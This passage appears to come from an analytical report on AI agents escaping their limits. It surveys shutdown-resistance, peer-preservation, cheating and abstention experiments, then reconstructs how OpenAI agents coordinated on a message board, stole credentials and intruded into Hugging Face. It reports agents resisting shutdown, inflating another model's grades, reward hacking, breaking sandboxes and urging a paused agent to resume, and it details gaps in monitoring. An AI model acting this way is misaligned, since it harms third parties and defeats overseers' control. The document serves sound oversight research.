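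To compare the two groups fairly, we have to allow for their sizes. If the agents discussed 100 tasks, 93 of them came from the 198 unsolved tasks, or 47%, and seven came from the other 700, or 1%. The number of tasks discussed cancels out, so the ratio is

(0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47.

A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the message board as one that some model had solved. Bouke reports the same ratio. The same models worked on both kinds of task, so differences in character between models cannot easily explain the ratio. Someone who knew which tasks no model had yet solved, but nothing about any model's character, could have predicted fairly well where the forbidden communication would occur.

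The factor of 47 could arise without failure making the agents more reckless, because agents that can't solve their task make more attempts. As with escapes, a 1% chance of turning to the message board at each attempt adds up to about 63% over 100 attempts. An agent that fails 100 times would therefore be 63 times as likely to turn to the board as one that succeeds on its first attempt, even if both had the same disposition.

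OpenAI also found that agents with a larger allowance for reasoning were more likely to take part in the message board. It gave some agents far more than its public products allow, because it wanted to measure the most they could do. More reasoning gives an agent more chances to probe its surroundings, and OpenAI says its agents often turned to forbidden methods as they went on. Both the difficulty of the task and the time allowed are things a developer can know before a run begins, without any insight into the model's motives. (OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online.)

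A model's behaviour also depends on its instructions and the software around it. After the intrusion, OpenAI measured how often a model would try to compromise systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran in the company's production harness with a prompt that encouraged it to stay within bounds. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its research set-up, and the figure is the largest drop it saw, not an average. Even so, a profile based on the research runs could have overestimated the same model's rate in production by a factor of a hundred.

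Other experiments support the same conclusion. Bouke describes a benchmark of impossible programming tasks that agents could pass only by cheating. Allowing the agents to give up reduced cheating from 54% to 9%. Across 1,800 runs in another study, researchers varied the pressure to reach a goal, the strength of the agent's restrictions and the opportunity to break them. Agents caused harm outside their limits only when they had both weakened restrictions and an opportunity, and they stopped once the researchers restored the restrictions.

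Character is still relevant. An unreleased research model carried out most of the intrusion, though OpenAI was also testing another model. OpenAI found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing had become more common over the course of training, apparently because they sometimes earned a reward. In one training task, a model had to set the time on a social media post, but the page had no control for this. The model gained administrator rights over its own environment, changed the time and received full credit. A profile made early in training would not have shown how far this habit later spread.

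These experiments also don't settle whether character or situation matters more in general. That would take testing many models in many situations, but OpenAI's comparisons mostly keep the same model and change its situation. They do suggest that a developer can predict a lot from the situation alone, and with less effort than from an audit that fails half the time on even the easiest models.

The situation is also easier to change than the model. The agent in the Saturday case might never have searched the log files if the harness had let it report that it could not reach the server and stop there. It had no such option, and its deadline was a day away when the server refused it access. The engineer would have learned very little about what the agent would do next from thousands of earlier runs in which the same model had every permission it needed, and much more from a few dozen in which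 it had just been locked out.

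## Experiments on AI models told to stop

Earlier runs can also show how a model reacts when asked to stop. On the company's own machines, the engineer can end a run whatever the agent does. But she may be asleep, or the agent may be running somewhere she can't reach. It then matters whether the agent stops when asked, and whether it gives up by itself when it can't do its task within its limits. Researchers have tested both since 2025.

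### Palisade's shutdown tests

The debate began with tests by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models. Thorstad writes that a model had to solve a series of maths problems, running a command to get each one. Partway through, it learned that its next request would trigger a shutdown script. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems. They ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, according to Perez.

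The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. Adding an instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when told to comply even if its task was unfinished. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction took priority over everything else.

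These figures are for instructions in the user's message. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter wording raised Grok 4's resistance from 93% to 97%. The difference may arise because Palisade also tried putting the instruction in the system prompt, where a developer gives a model its standing instructions.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that the instructions may not have made clear to the models which of two orders mattered more. The user had told them to finish the problems, and shutting down would prevent that. The researchers built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. They counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, which is stricter than Palisade's measure.

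| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown in the instructions | 7% |
| Instructions warn of a possible shutdown and require the model to comply | 84% |
| Instructions also give shutdown priority over the task and explain how to comply | 100% |
| As above, and the model learns that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

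The clarified instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs. If models had a strong drive to survive, the threat of replacement should have revealed it. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean three or four failures among 1,200 agents.

Palisade's researchers agree that the models were mostly trying to finish their task, and say they never attributed the resistance to a survival drive. But they found their own version of the clarified instruction didn't eliminate resistance in every model. They also point out that someone who searches long enough can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour, so one successful prompt doesn't explain why the behaviour occurred.

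The two groups disagree less than the headlines suggest. An agent that avoids shutdown so that it can finish its work is behaving as Soares and colleagues predicted. The DeepMind result adds an easy remedy, provided that somebody foresees the conflict. In the Saturday case, the engineer didn't tell the agent what to do if somebody tried to halt it.

### Requests that a model can check

A model may have a good reason to ignore a shutdown message, because agents read files and web pages written by strangers, who could plant a false order in them. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) therefore gave models a tool to check whether a request carried a trusted operator's signature. They inserted a shutdown request partway through recordings of agents at work and observed what the model did next. They tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 tasks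 or sessions, for 63,000 trials in total.

Models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on a set of software repairs, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. The table shows the command-line results, along with two smaller tests that had no signature check. The request to stop was genuine in one of these tests, but in the other, Biyani and colleagues hid a false request in data that the agent read, so the right response was to carry on.

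| Model | Ignored a request it could check | Ignored a request it could not check | Obeyed a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

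Fable 5, an Anthropic model, appears to obey a stop request perfectly when it can verify the request, but tends to resist when it can't. Gemini 3.1 Pro stops readily, so a stranger could switch it off. A company that wants its agents to stop when told should probably sign its stop requests, so that agents can verify them, before trying to change the model's character.

In the developer sessions, 61% of the failures came after the signature check had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models gave unfinished work as their reason for continuing. When a message announced that Kimi K3 had used 95% of its token budget and must stop, it wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On both sets of benchmark tasks, most models that failed to comply issued the next command without refusing or asking for a delay. The engineer would therefore have to watch what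 the agent did after her message, because it might never reply.

### Models that protect other models

A model may also interfere with the shutdown of a different model. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes experiments by computer scientists at Berkeley and Santa Cruz. Each of seven models had to grade another model's work or manage files at a fictional company. Doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown, and the model had no instructions to prevent this.

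All seven models sometimes protected the other model, for example by inflating its grades. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the other model's shutdown in 99.7% of trials when the two had a good working history. Claude Haiku 4.5 objected openly and refused to do the task. Models also treated their own shutdown differently when another model was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials when it knew of another model and in 1% when it did not.

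*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, found the same tendency. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the original figures, but its rate for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. The original researchers also got results that differed from their published ones when they reran their test on Gemini 3 Flash, so the 99.7% figure is a poor guide to how that model behaves today.

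In another test in the replication, a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade took the other model's place. The four models tested protected the human about as much as they had protected an AI. This is evidence against a special loyalty among AI models. The models may have learned a general reluctance to harm colleagues, or they may be role-playing, which the Berkeley researchers list among the possible causes. The researchers say they don't know which cause is right.

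Prompts that stress the importance of the task might also encourage such behaviour. According to Kahn, Google DeepMind researchers concluded in March 2026 that such prompts explained most earlier findings of models scheming to save themselves, and that real business prompts almost never contain such language. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley work, said her prompts didn't contain it either.

Whatever its cause, this behaviour matters to defenders because many companies have one AI model check another's work. If the monitor has information that an alert will end the run, it may withhold the alert. Even monitors that don't withhold alerts miss some misbehaviour, and how much they miss depends on the task and on what they can read.

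### Giving up without a request

People don't need to stop an agent that hands back a task it can't do within its limits. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested how often agents take a shortcut instead. They gave ten models seven realistic office tasks, each with an approved route and a shortcut, such as overriding the controls that were about to shut down a machine. In most versions, the rules forbade the shortcut.

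The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models were responsible for two thirds of those cases. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues blocked the approved route, so that an agent could succeed only by taking the shortcut, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. Telling agents that success was critical had no comparable effect. The agent in the Saturday case faced this kind of blocked route when the server denied it access.

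Letting a model give up on a task can greatly reduce cheating. The drop from 54% to 9% that Bouke cites comes from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which used programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written specification. Those rates are for GPT-5 on one set of tasks, and the run ended as soon as the model flagged the task for a person. The same option cut o3's rate from 49% to 12% but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. It caused a relatively small drop in the models' performance on ordinary tasks.

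In the competing-hazards model, such an option raises the chance that a run ends in a voluntary stop before it ends in an escape. Bouke notes that it might also make the agent less inclined to cheat, and that the two effects cannot be separated using the published totals. The option helps only if it works. Bouke describes an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that tried to abort a task in a security test, failed because somebody had misconfigured the command, and tried to give up seven more times.

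Newer models still cheat when they can't succeed, but at very different rates. In *Truthgate*, published in November, Ghosh (2026) ran part of ImpossibleBench on three Anthropic models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7% of the impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 on 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 on 1.7%. On a subset of 60 tasks, Sonnet cheated 22 times. It cheated eight times when told that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, six times when told that the session was recorded, and once when plainly forbidden to use the trick. It did just as well on the solvable tasks with these instructions as without them.

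Ghosh then asked the models for a final report after each of 55 cheats, and they admitted the cheat every time. Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned it in any of 52 cases without being asked. Investigators should therefore ask for a report, although an agent that was deliberately hiding something might not admit it.

These results also count against using repeated failure as an early warning, although it is one of the signs Raftari wants monitors to look for. In Ghosh's runs, the number of failed tests in a row predicted cheating no better than chance. Sixteen of the 55 cheats were in the model's first attempt at a solution, before it had run any test, so a monitor that waited for repeated failure would have missed at least those. Repeated failure may be a better sign in a run that lasts a weekend, because these tasks were short and the contradiction was easy to see.

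### Knowing when to stop

An agent can hand a task back only if it realises that it should. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* They took tasks that several models had solved and removed a tool that every successful run had used. This produced 1,036 tasks, and about 94% of those checked in a sample were truly impossible. Nine models had to judge whether each task was possible before starting. They wrongly went ahead in between 23.5% (GPT-5.5) and 73.9% (a small Qwen model) of cases. Dividing the work between a model that plans and a model that acts cut the rate from 54.6% to 17.5% in one comparison.

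A model could do well on Cheng and colleagues' impossible tasks by refusing everything. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by using pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one version, and a single change in the other means it should refuse or ask a question. A model gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random would average at most 25%.

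The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions of the task right in 59.5% of 263 pairs. On average, models acted correctly in 81% of cases where they should act, but held back in only 59% of cases where they should not. They were no better at holding back when the action would change something than when the task only called for a report. A model that solved the first version of a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back on the second.

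In about 18% of the cases that called for restraint, the agent took no harmful action but failed to explain that it had stopped. In 2.6%, it took the action or delivered the work, then claimed to have refrained. Among the tasks where the problem appeared only once work had begun, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen the warning in a tool's output.

An agent that carries on after deciding to stop can also undo a correct decision. Bouke summarises HopRefusalBench, a benchmark for agents that search for answers to questions, in which further searching overturned between 20% and 67% of initially correct refusals. Letting the agent end its run as soon as it decides to stop, as in ImpossibleBench, would prevent this.

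### What the tests can establish

Most evaluations measure either stopping or misbehaviour, but not both. Of the 102 evaluations that Bouke audited, 87 recorded whether an agent did something out of bounds or broke its specification, while 26 treated a safe stop as an outcome in its own right. Twenty did both, or 33 counting those that recorded stopping in some lesser form. In 79 of the 102, agents that ran out of time or attempts were not separated from agents that failed. One person did most of the coding, and a second reader disagreed on some details, but the most generous reading of the doubtful cases raises the 20 only to 27.

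The omission matters because two agents with the same escape rate can pose very different risks, and an evaluation that records only escapes would not distinguish them. Suppose each agent escapes in 10% of runs when allowed ten attempts. In the other 90%, the first agent hands the task back, while the second keeps trying until its attempts run out. If allowed 100 attempts, the first still escapes in 10% of runs, but the second escapes in about 65% if its chance per attempt stays the same.

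A good test can measure how often a model stops with a particular set of instructions and tools on a particular kind of task. Qwen 3.8 ignored 0.9% of the requests it could check in one set of tasks and 11.7% in another, so even a result from 3,000 trials may not carry over to other tasks. Such tests are still useful for comparing models and finding which instructions work.

These experiments are less informative if the model recognises the test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The average was about 0.95 or higher for the two sets of benchmark tasks, and 0.79 for the real developer sessions with a shutdown request added. Ordinary transcripts from real use averaged 0.81, so the developer sessions looked no more like tests than real use did. But the tested model may notice cues that the two judging models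 did not.

A model that treats a situation as a possible test might behave better than it would in real use, but in the DeepMind experiment Gemini may have behaved worse. Of the runs where Gemini didn't comply at once, 33% included reasoning about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The figure was 89% when the instructions had warned it about a shutdown.

These experiments also don't show what a model would do after leaving its developer's machines. In *ShutdownMod*, the request to stop always arrives, and the software blocks any command the model tries to run. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send a request would count as fully compliant. The agents also pursue only the tasks they have just received, and an agent with a goal from training might resist more. If the agent in the Saturday case had copied itself to an outside server, the engineer might have no way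 to send it a request, in which case its record of obeying requests would no longer help her.

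## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, hour by hour

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody asked them to stop. The people who could have ended the runs either did not know what the agents were doing or had decided to let them continue. Both companies later published timelines, so we can measure how long people took to notice and stop the agents. Times are in UTC, which was seven hours ahead of San Francisco, where OpenAI is based.

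The agents were taking ExploitGym, the test of 898 hacking tasks during which they left one another messages. They worked in sandboxes without internet access, but they could install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its own network and that could download from the internet.

### Warnings in May and June

The message board began by accident, weeks before the July tests. At 17:06 on 12 May, an agent in a training run could not get a file that its task required, so it left a note in Artifactory to ask whether another agent had it. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login, so they did not have to break in. On 26 May, agents also found a way to make Artifactory fetch material from the internet.

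At about this time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board, along with some of the forbidden internet access. OpenAI therefore took about two weeks to detect the message board and perhaps only hours or days to detect the internet access. It could have stopped the agents fairly easily by closing the message board or pausing the training runs before anything serious happened. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the next incident did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. OpenAI does not say what the team did after noticing the agent's activity.

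Nobody seems to have noticed another warning until September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found that agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as 13 May. OpenAI had already disclosed that an agent used a stolen credential that day, but the researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the probing went further. They found no sign that it led to a breach. Wiedermann-Moeller argues that catching it in May could have prevented the July intrusion. That is possible, but OpenAI caught other misbehaviour in May and the intrusion still happened, so detecting this too would have helped only if the warning had reached someone prepared to act on it.

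The delay affected the training of a later model, though nobody could see this at the time. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reports that on 11 June OpenAI began training a new, highly persistent model with access to Artifactory and to the messages that earlier agents had left there. The research model behind most of the July intrusion learned its habits while the message board and the route to the internet were both open.

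At 20:15 on Friday 26 June, agents in a hacking test gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that somebody was scanning its research network. The responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

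This was the best chance anyone had to prevent the intrusion. OpenAI's responders had an alarm and knew which test had triggered it, so they had already done most of the diagnosis that the engineer in the invented case still has to do. Halting the test would have meant little more than some wasted computing time and a delay.

OpenAI gives no reason for the decision. The most likely explanation is that the responders, having traced the alert to a hacking test, thought the test accounted for it, since such tests are supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. Their diagnosis was probably also incomplete. The agents had created the unauthorised administrator account the evening before the June alert, but OpenAI mentions it only among the findings of a later investigation, on 5 July. Staff might have decided differently if they had known that the agents controlled Artifactory.

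OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked the outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. This makes OpenAI's account of May and June harder to check than its account of July.

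### The rebuild and the restart

Late on Saturday 4 July, the agents sent so much traffic through Artifactory that it went down. At 19:50 on Sunday, the staff who were restoring it opened a security incident. They found that somebody had taken control of the whole service. They took it offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was online by 01:16 on Monday, less than five and a half hours after they opened the incident.

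OpenAI could react within hours when its staff believed they had a security problem, but they treated this one as a problem with Artifactory. They blocked the route the agents had used to gain control and reported the flaw to the software's developer. The rebuild deleted the message board as a side effect. An internal team had seen the board in May and the on-call staff had seen it again in June, but OpenAI's leaders still did not understand why it mattered that separate agents were working together. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

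At this point OpenAI only had to keep the tests off until it understood what had happened, which didn't require anyone to detect or stop an agent. To see the need for this, its leaders would have had to predict that the agents would look for another way out. These agents had been finding ways around their limits for two months, and the new model had trained among them, so closing the known holes was a less reasonable response than it would be to an intruder who happened to find one.

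OpenAI's logs show one more sign before the restart. At 12:56 on 6 July, less than 12 hours after the rebuilt Artifactory came online, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. Raftari wants monitors to pause agents for this sort of probing. An attempt succeeded at 00:06 on 8 July, about 47 hours after the repair. OpenAI would have benefited from Schwartau's advice to assume a protection time of zero.

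### Three working days without an alarm

The table gives the main steps from there to the end of the intrusion. Most of the times come from OpenAI. The first and last actions and the time of administrator access come from Hugging Face's reconstruction, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Time (UTC) | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Wed 8 July, 00:06 | Reached the internet again |
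| Wed 8 July, 16:01 | Set up a new message board |
| Thu 9 July, 02:28 | First action that Hugging Face later recovered |
| Fri 10 July, 09:41 | Shared 14 working Hugging Face user credentials, which they had found in public |
| Sat 11 July, 04:38 | Obtained secrets from a Hugging Face machine |
| Sat 11 July, 16:07 | Ran their first command on a Hugging Face machine |
| Sat 11 July, 22:43 | Gained administrator access to several groups of machines |
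| Mon 13 July, 00:50 | Downloaded private source code |
| Mon 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action |

Hugging Face and OpenAI give different times for what appears to be the same step, in which the agents ran commands on a third company's machine. Hugging Face puts it at 04:01 on 9 July, and OpenAI puts it at 08:30. Intervals of a few hours calculated from these timelines are therefore approximate.

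OpenAI's agents were outside their limits from Wednesday to Friday, all ordinary working days. They had internet access for 88 hours before they ran a command at Hugging Face. Anyone at OpenAI who understood this could have ended the tests, but no alarm prompted anyone to look. Until then, OpenAI had mostly used its monitoring of models' written reasoning on internal coding work, and much less on research runs like these. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, by Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, adds that OpenAI often runs several tests at once and that staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the report contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them.

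The agents had been quite open in their reasoning about what they were doing. One wrote that it was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized", but carried on to get the solution. Another decided that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. Then a different agent posted a go-ahead on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The competing-hazards model treats a voluntary stop as final, but here other agents could persuade a stopped agent to resume.

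The agents also gained nothing by continuing. OpenAI found that most had already obtained the correct answer to their task by cheating. Some had read online that the test also checked how an agent found its answer, so they kept attacking Hugging Face in search of a proper solution, although OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

### Forty-six hours at Hugging Face

The agents posted the first Hugging Face secrets on their message board at 05:04 on Saturday, 26 minutes after obtaining them. Hugging Face would have had to notice the theft and respond within those 26 minutes to prevent the post. It then had another 11 hours before the agents ran their first command, and six and a half more before they gained administrator access to several groups of machines. OpenAI says the agents went from one machine to control over several groups in under 13 hours.

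Hugging Face cut off the agents' network access on Monday, and the last recovered action came about 46 hours after the first command. By then the agents had had administrator access for more than a day and a half. They had copied private source code and credentials for databases, cloud services and the company's messaging platform.

These intervals would have given the engineer in the invented case enough time to act. If a monitor had recognised the first command within five minutes and she had taken 45 minutes to halt the intrusion, she would have finished almost six hours before the agents became administrators. Cutting off one machine early might not have stopped the agents, since they already held other credentials, but it would have shown Hugging Face that its systems had been breached.

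Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company discovered the intrusion when an AI system that sorts security alerts connected several signals. But according to noze's account of the later timeline, several layers of the company's defences produced signals over the weekend, during the attack, and nothing raised their priority and nobody connected them while it was still going on. Perhaps the system made the connection only near the end. It is unclear how the 46 hours divide between detection and reaction, but Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages somebody within minutes on "any day of the week". That suggests the delay was mainly in detection, and that the weekend made it worse.

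Diagnosis was also slow. Even with AI models reading the log of more than 17,000 events, it took hours, though people would normally have needed days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. It then ran an open-weight model on its own machines.

### Fast, or merely tireless?

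Hugging Face describes the attack as running at machine speed. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* counts 17,613 actions, and from the first to the last is just under 108 hours. This gives

17,613 ÷ (107.8 × 60) ≈ 2.7 actions a minute.

A person can type commands at that rate, but not for four and a half days without sleep. Working eight hours a day, they would need about 13 and a half days. By coincidence, this is close to the couple of weeks that a talented hacker would need for such an attack, according to people familiar with the case cited in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. Much of the agents' advantage over that hacker could come from working without breaks.

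About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to METR's count in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). If they carried out all 17,613 recovered actions, each performed about 25 on average. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed, but Hugging Face stressed that such agents can try many paths and quickly replace those that fail. Even if each action independently had only a 1 in 5,000 chance of opening a useful path, the chance of at least one success across all 17,613 would be about 97%.

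The agents' pace varied from day to day. They carried out 1,135 actions on Friday and 7,677 on Saturday, or 5.3 a minute over the whole of Saturday. noze interprets this as a slow search for a way in, followed by a rush once the agents found one. One action can also start a script that does many things, so counting actions understates what the agents did. They were certainly faster than a human team in the 26 minutes after the first theft.

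The agents' persistence mattered more than the speed of each action, which does not explain why nobody stopped them. An agent that needs hours to gain control gives a person who gets a clear alert enough time to stop it. But these agents could keep working through a weekend, and a defender who misses the first signals then has to deal with everything the agents have done by Monday.

### How OpenAI found out

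Hugging Face had ended the intrusion but did not know whose agents were responsible, and the agents were still running at OpenAI. It published its disclosure on Thursday 16 July. On Friday, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. By the time the companies next spoke, Hugging Face had reported the attack to the FBI, according to Satter and colleagues.

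Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had turned to the company's internal network. At 12:03 on Sunday 19 July (5:03 a.m. in San Francisco), the company's security monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity connected with Artifactory. This was almost six days after the last recovered action at Hugging Face and more than 11 days after the agents had regained internet access.

Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. OpenAI's timeline lists what the agents did in the meantime:

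| Time after the alert | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| 2 h 40 min | Read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself |
| 3 h 56 min | Took full control of a machine outside their sandbox |
| 4 h 45 min | Created an administrator account |
| 5 h 31 min | Solved one of their hacking tasks |
| 5 h 34 min | (Responders began stopping the tests) |

These five and a half hours are the clearest measurement of reaction time in the case, and they are about seven times as long as the 45 minutes assumed for the invented engineer. She has to halt one run, whereas OpenAI's staff first had to connect an odd pattern of account activity with a particular test. It is unclear how they spent the time, but diagnosis probably took longer than answering the alert. An automatic stop would have helped only if it could have acted on the first, ambiguous alert, since that was all anyone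 had for some time.

The agents running on 19 July regained administrator access by using digital keys that earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory that anyone on the network could read. These later agents used a different research model from the one behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. Ending every run on 13 July would not have removed the keys.

Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 folders the agents had used for messages. They also found credentials for Hugging Face among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in. It had also found the outside account that the agents had used for storage, and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory. The two companies discovered through this routine request that they were investigating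 the same incident, and neither had made the connection by tracing the attack.

OpenAI blocked the test from running anywhere that day, a week after the last action at Hugging Face. Making sure nothing else was running took longer. By 23 July, staff reported they had shut down all work involving the research model and related models, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the research model. Somebody then found another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family that was still receiving a little traffic. OpenAI shut it down on 29 July, nine days after it first contained the agents.

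There is no sign that this last checkpoint did any harm. But OpenAI took more than a week to find every copy it wanted to stop, even though it was searching its own machines.

### Slow to notice or slow to act?

Several people at OpenAI recognised part of what the agents were doing, at different times. Containment came on 20 July, 69 days after the first note on the message board. The table shows how many of those days fell before and after recognition, depending on which moment counts as recognition.

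| Moment of recognition | Detection time | Reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team sees the message board, about 26 May | 14 days | 55 days |
| On-call staff trace the alert to the test, 27 June | 46 days | 23 days |
| Security tool raises the decisive alert, 19 July | 68 days | 1 day |

The middle row fits the facts better than the last row, which makes this look like a monitoring failure that a better monitor could fix. The people on call on 27 June were responsible for such alerts, and they identified both the test and the forbidden channel. Most of the 23 days that followed resulted from their decision and from the decision ten days later to restart the tests. OpenAI was training new models and starting new runs during this time, so the figures measure how long the practice continued, not how long any one agent was active.

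Hugging Face's 46 hours began with an attack it had no reason to expect, and nobody there is known to have looked at the evidence and let the agents continue. OpenAI had several warnings and could have halted the agents at any time. It was slower than Hugging Face mainly because the people who saw each warning did not think it serious enough, or did not tell anyone who would have.

### Would today's monitoring have been early enough?

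OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If the breach began with the theft of secrets at 04:38 on 11 July, the page would have come before 04:38 on 10 July. By then the agents had been using the internet for two days and the new message board for a day and a half, so a monitor would not have needed to be especially quick to meet that deadline. The agents' reasoning was also explicit enough that a monitor would have had plenty to detect.

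A day would also have been enough time to act. On 19 July the staff took five and a half hours to begin halting the tests, and at that speed they would have had more than 18 hours left.

It is less certain that the agents would have been stopped. A tool also raised the alarm on 27 June, 14 days before the agents stole the secrets, and the on-call staff let the test continue. They might have made the same decision if they had been paged again about the same kind of test. OpenAI's claim therefore depends at least as much on its new rule, which requires staff to pause the activity unless they can show that the alarm is false, as on the monitor.

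The claim also comes from OpenAI's own test of its monitor on an attack it had already studied. During the investigation, OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to detect the kinds of behaviour involved in the incident, so it would be surprising if the improved monitor missed it. The test therefore gives little evidence of how the monitor would do on a different kind of attack. Agents that had learned to keep their plans out of their written reasoning would be a harder test.

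OpenAI does not say how often the monitor raises false alarms, and in a hacking test almost every run contains something that looks like an attack. Suppose the company carries out 10,000 such runs a day and the monitor wrongly pages staff about 1% of them. At half an hour each, those 100 pages would take 50 hours of work a day. Staff would either pause many harmless tests or start dismissing alerts without properly checking them, much as somebody did on 27 June. The claim is quite believable if false pages are rare, but if they are common, staff might have received the page about this intrusion on time and given it no more attention than the others.

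OpenAI also tried a safeguard that does not depend on on-call staff responding to an alert. In its products, a second model can review an agent's riskier actions before they take effect and either block them or ask the user. When OpenAI ran this reviewer on records from the incident, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. OpenAI had left it out of the July tests because it wanted to measure what the models could do without safeguards. A reviewer that blocked every attack would make a hacking test useless, so one used in such a test would have to allow attacks on the assigned target and block all others.

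## The investigation after the Hugging Face intrusion

Once the agents were shut down, investigators could spend weeks on questions that the engineer in the invented case has to answer in one night. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk work for METR. Greenblatt reports that they spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They could therefore read much of what the agents were thinking, whereas a police profiler has to guess an offender's thoughts from a crime scene.

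They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI requested the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how far the agents would have gone in other circumstances. They also did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation.

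The research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents was unavailable too. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could no longer use it. This was a sensible way to stop the model, but it prevented the investigators from rerunning it in the same situation with one detail changed. For example, they could read that an agent had turned to cheating because its task looked impossible, but they could not test that explanation by giving the model a solvable task and seeing whether it still cheated.

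### Checking for missing evidence

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and part of the message board, then about 200 more transcripts. The full board, with 1.2 million entries, arrived late on the last day. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and the investigators could not tell how much that search had missed.

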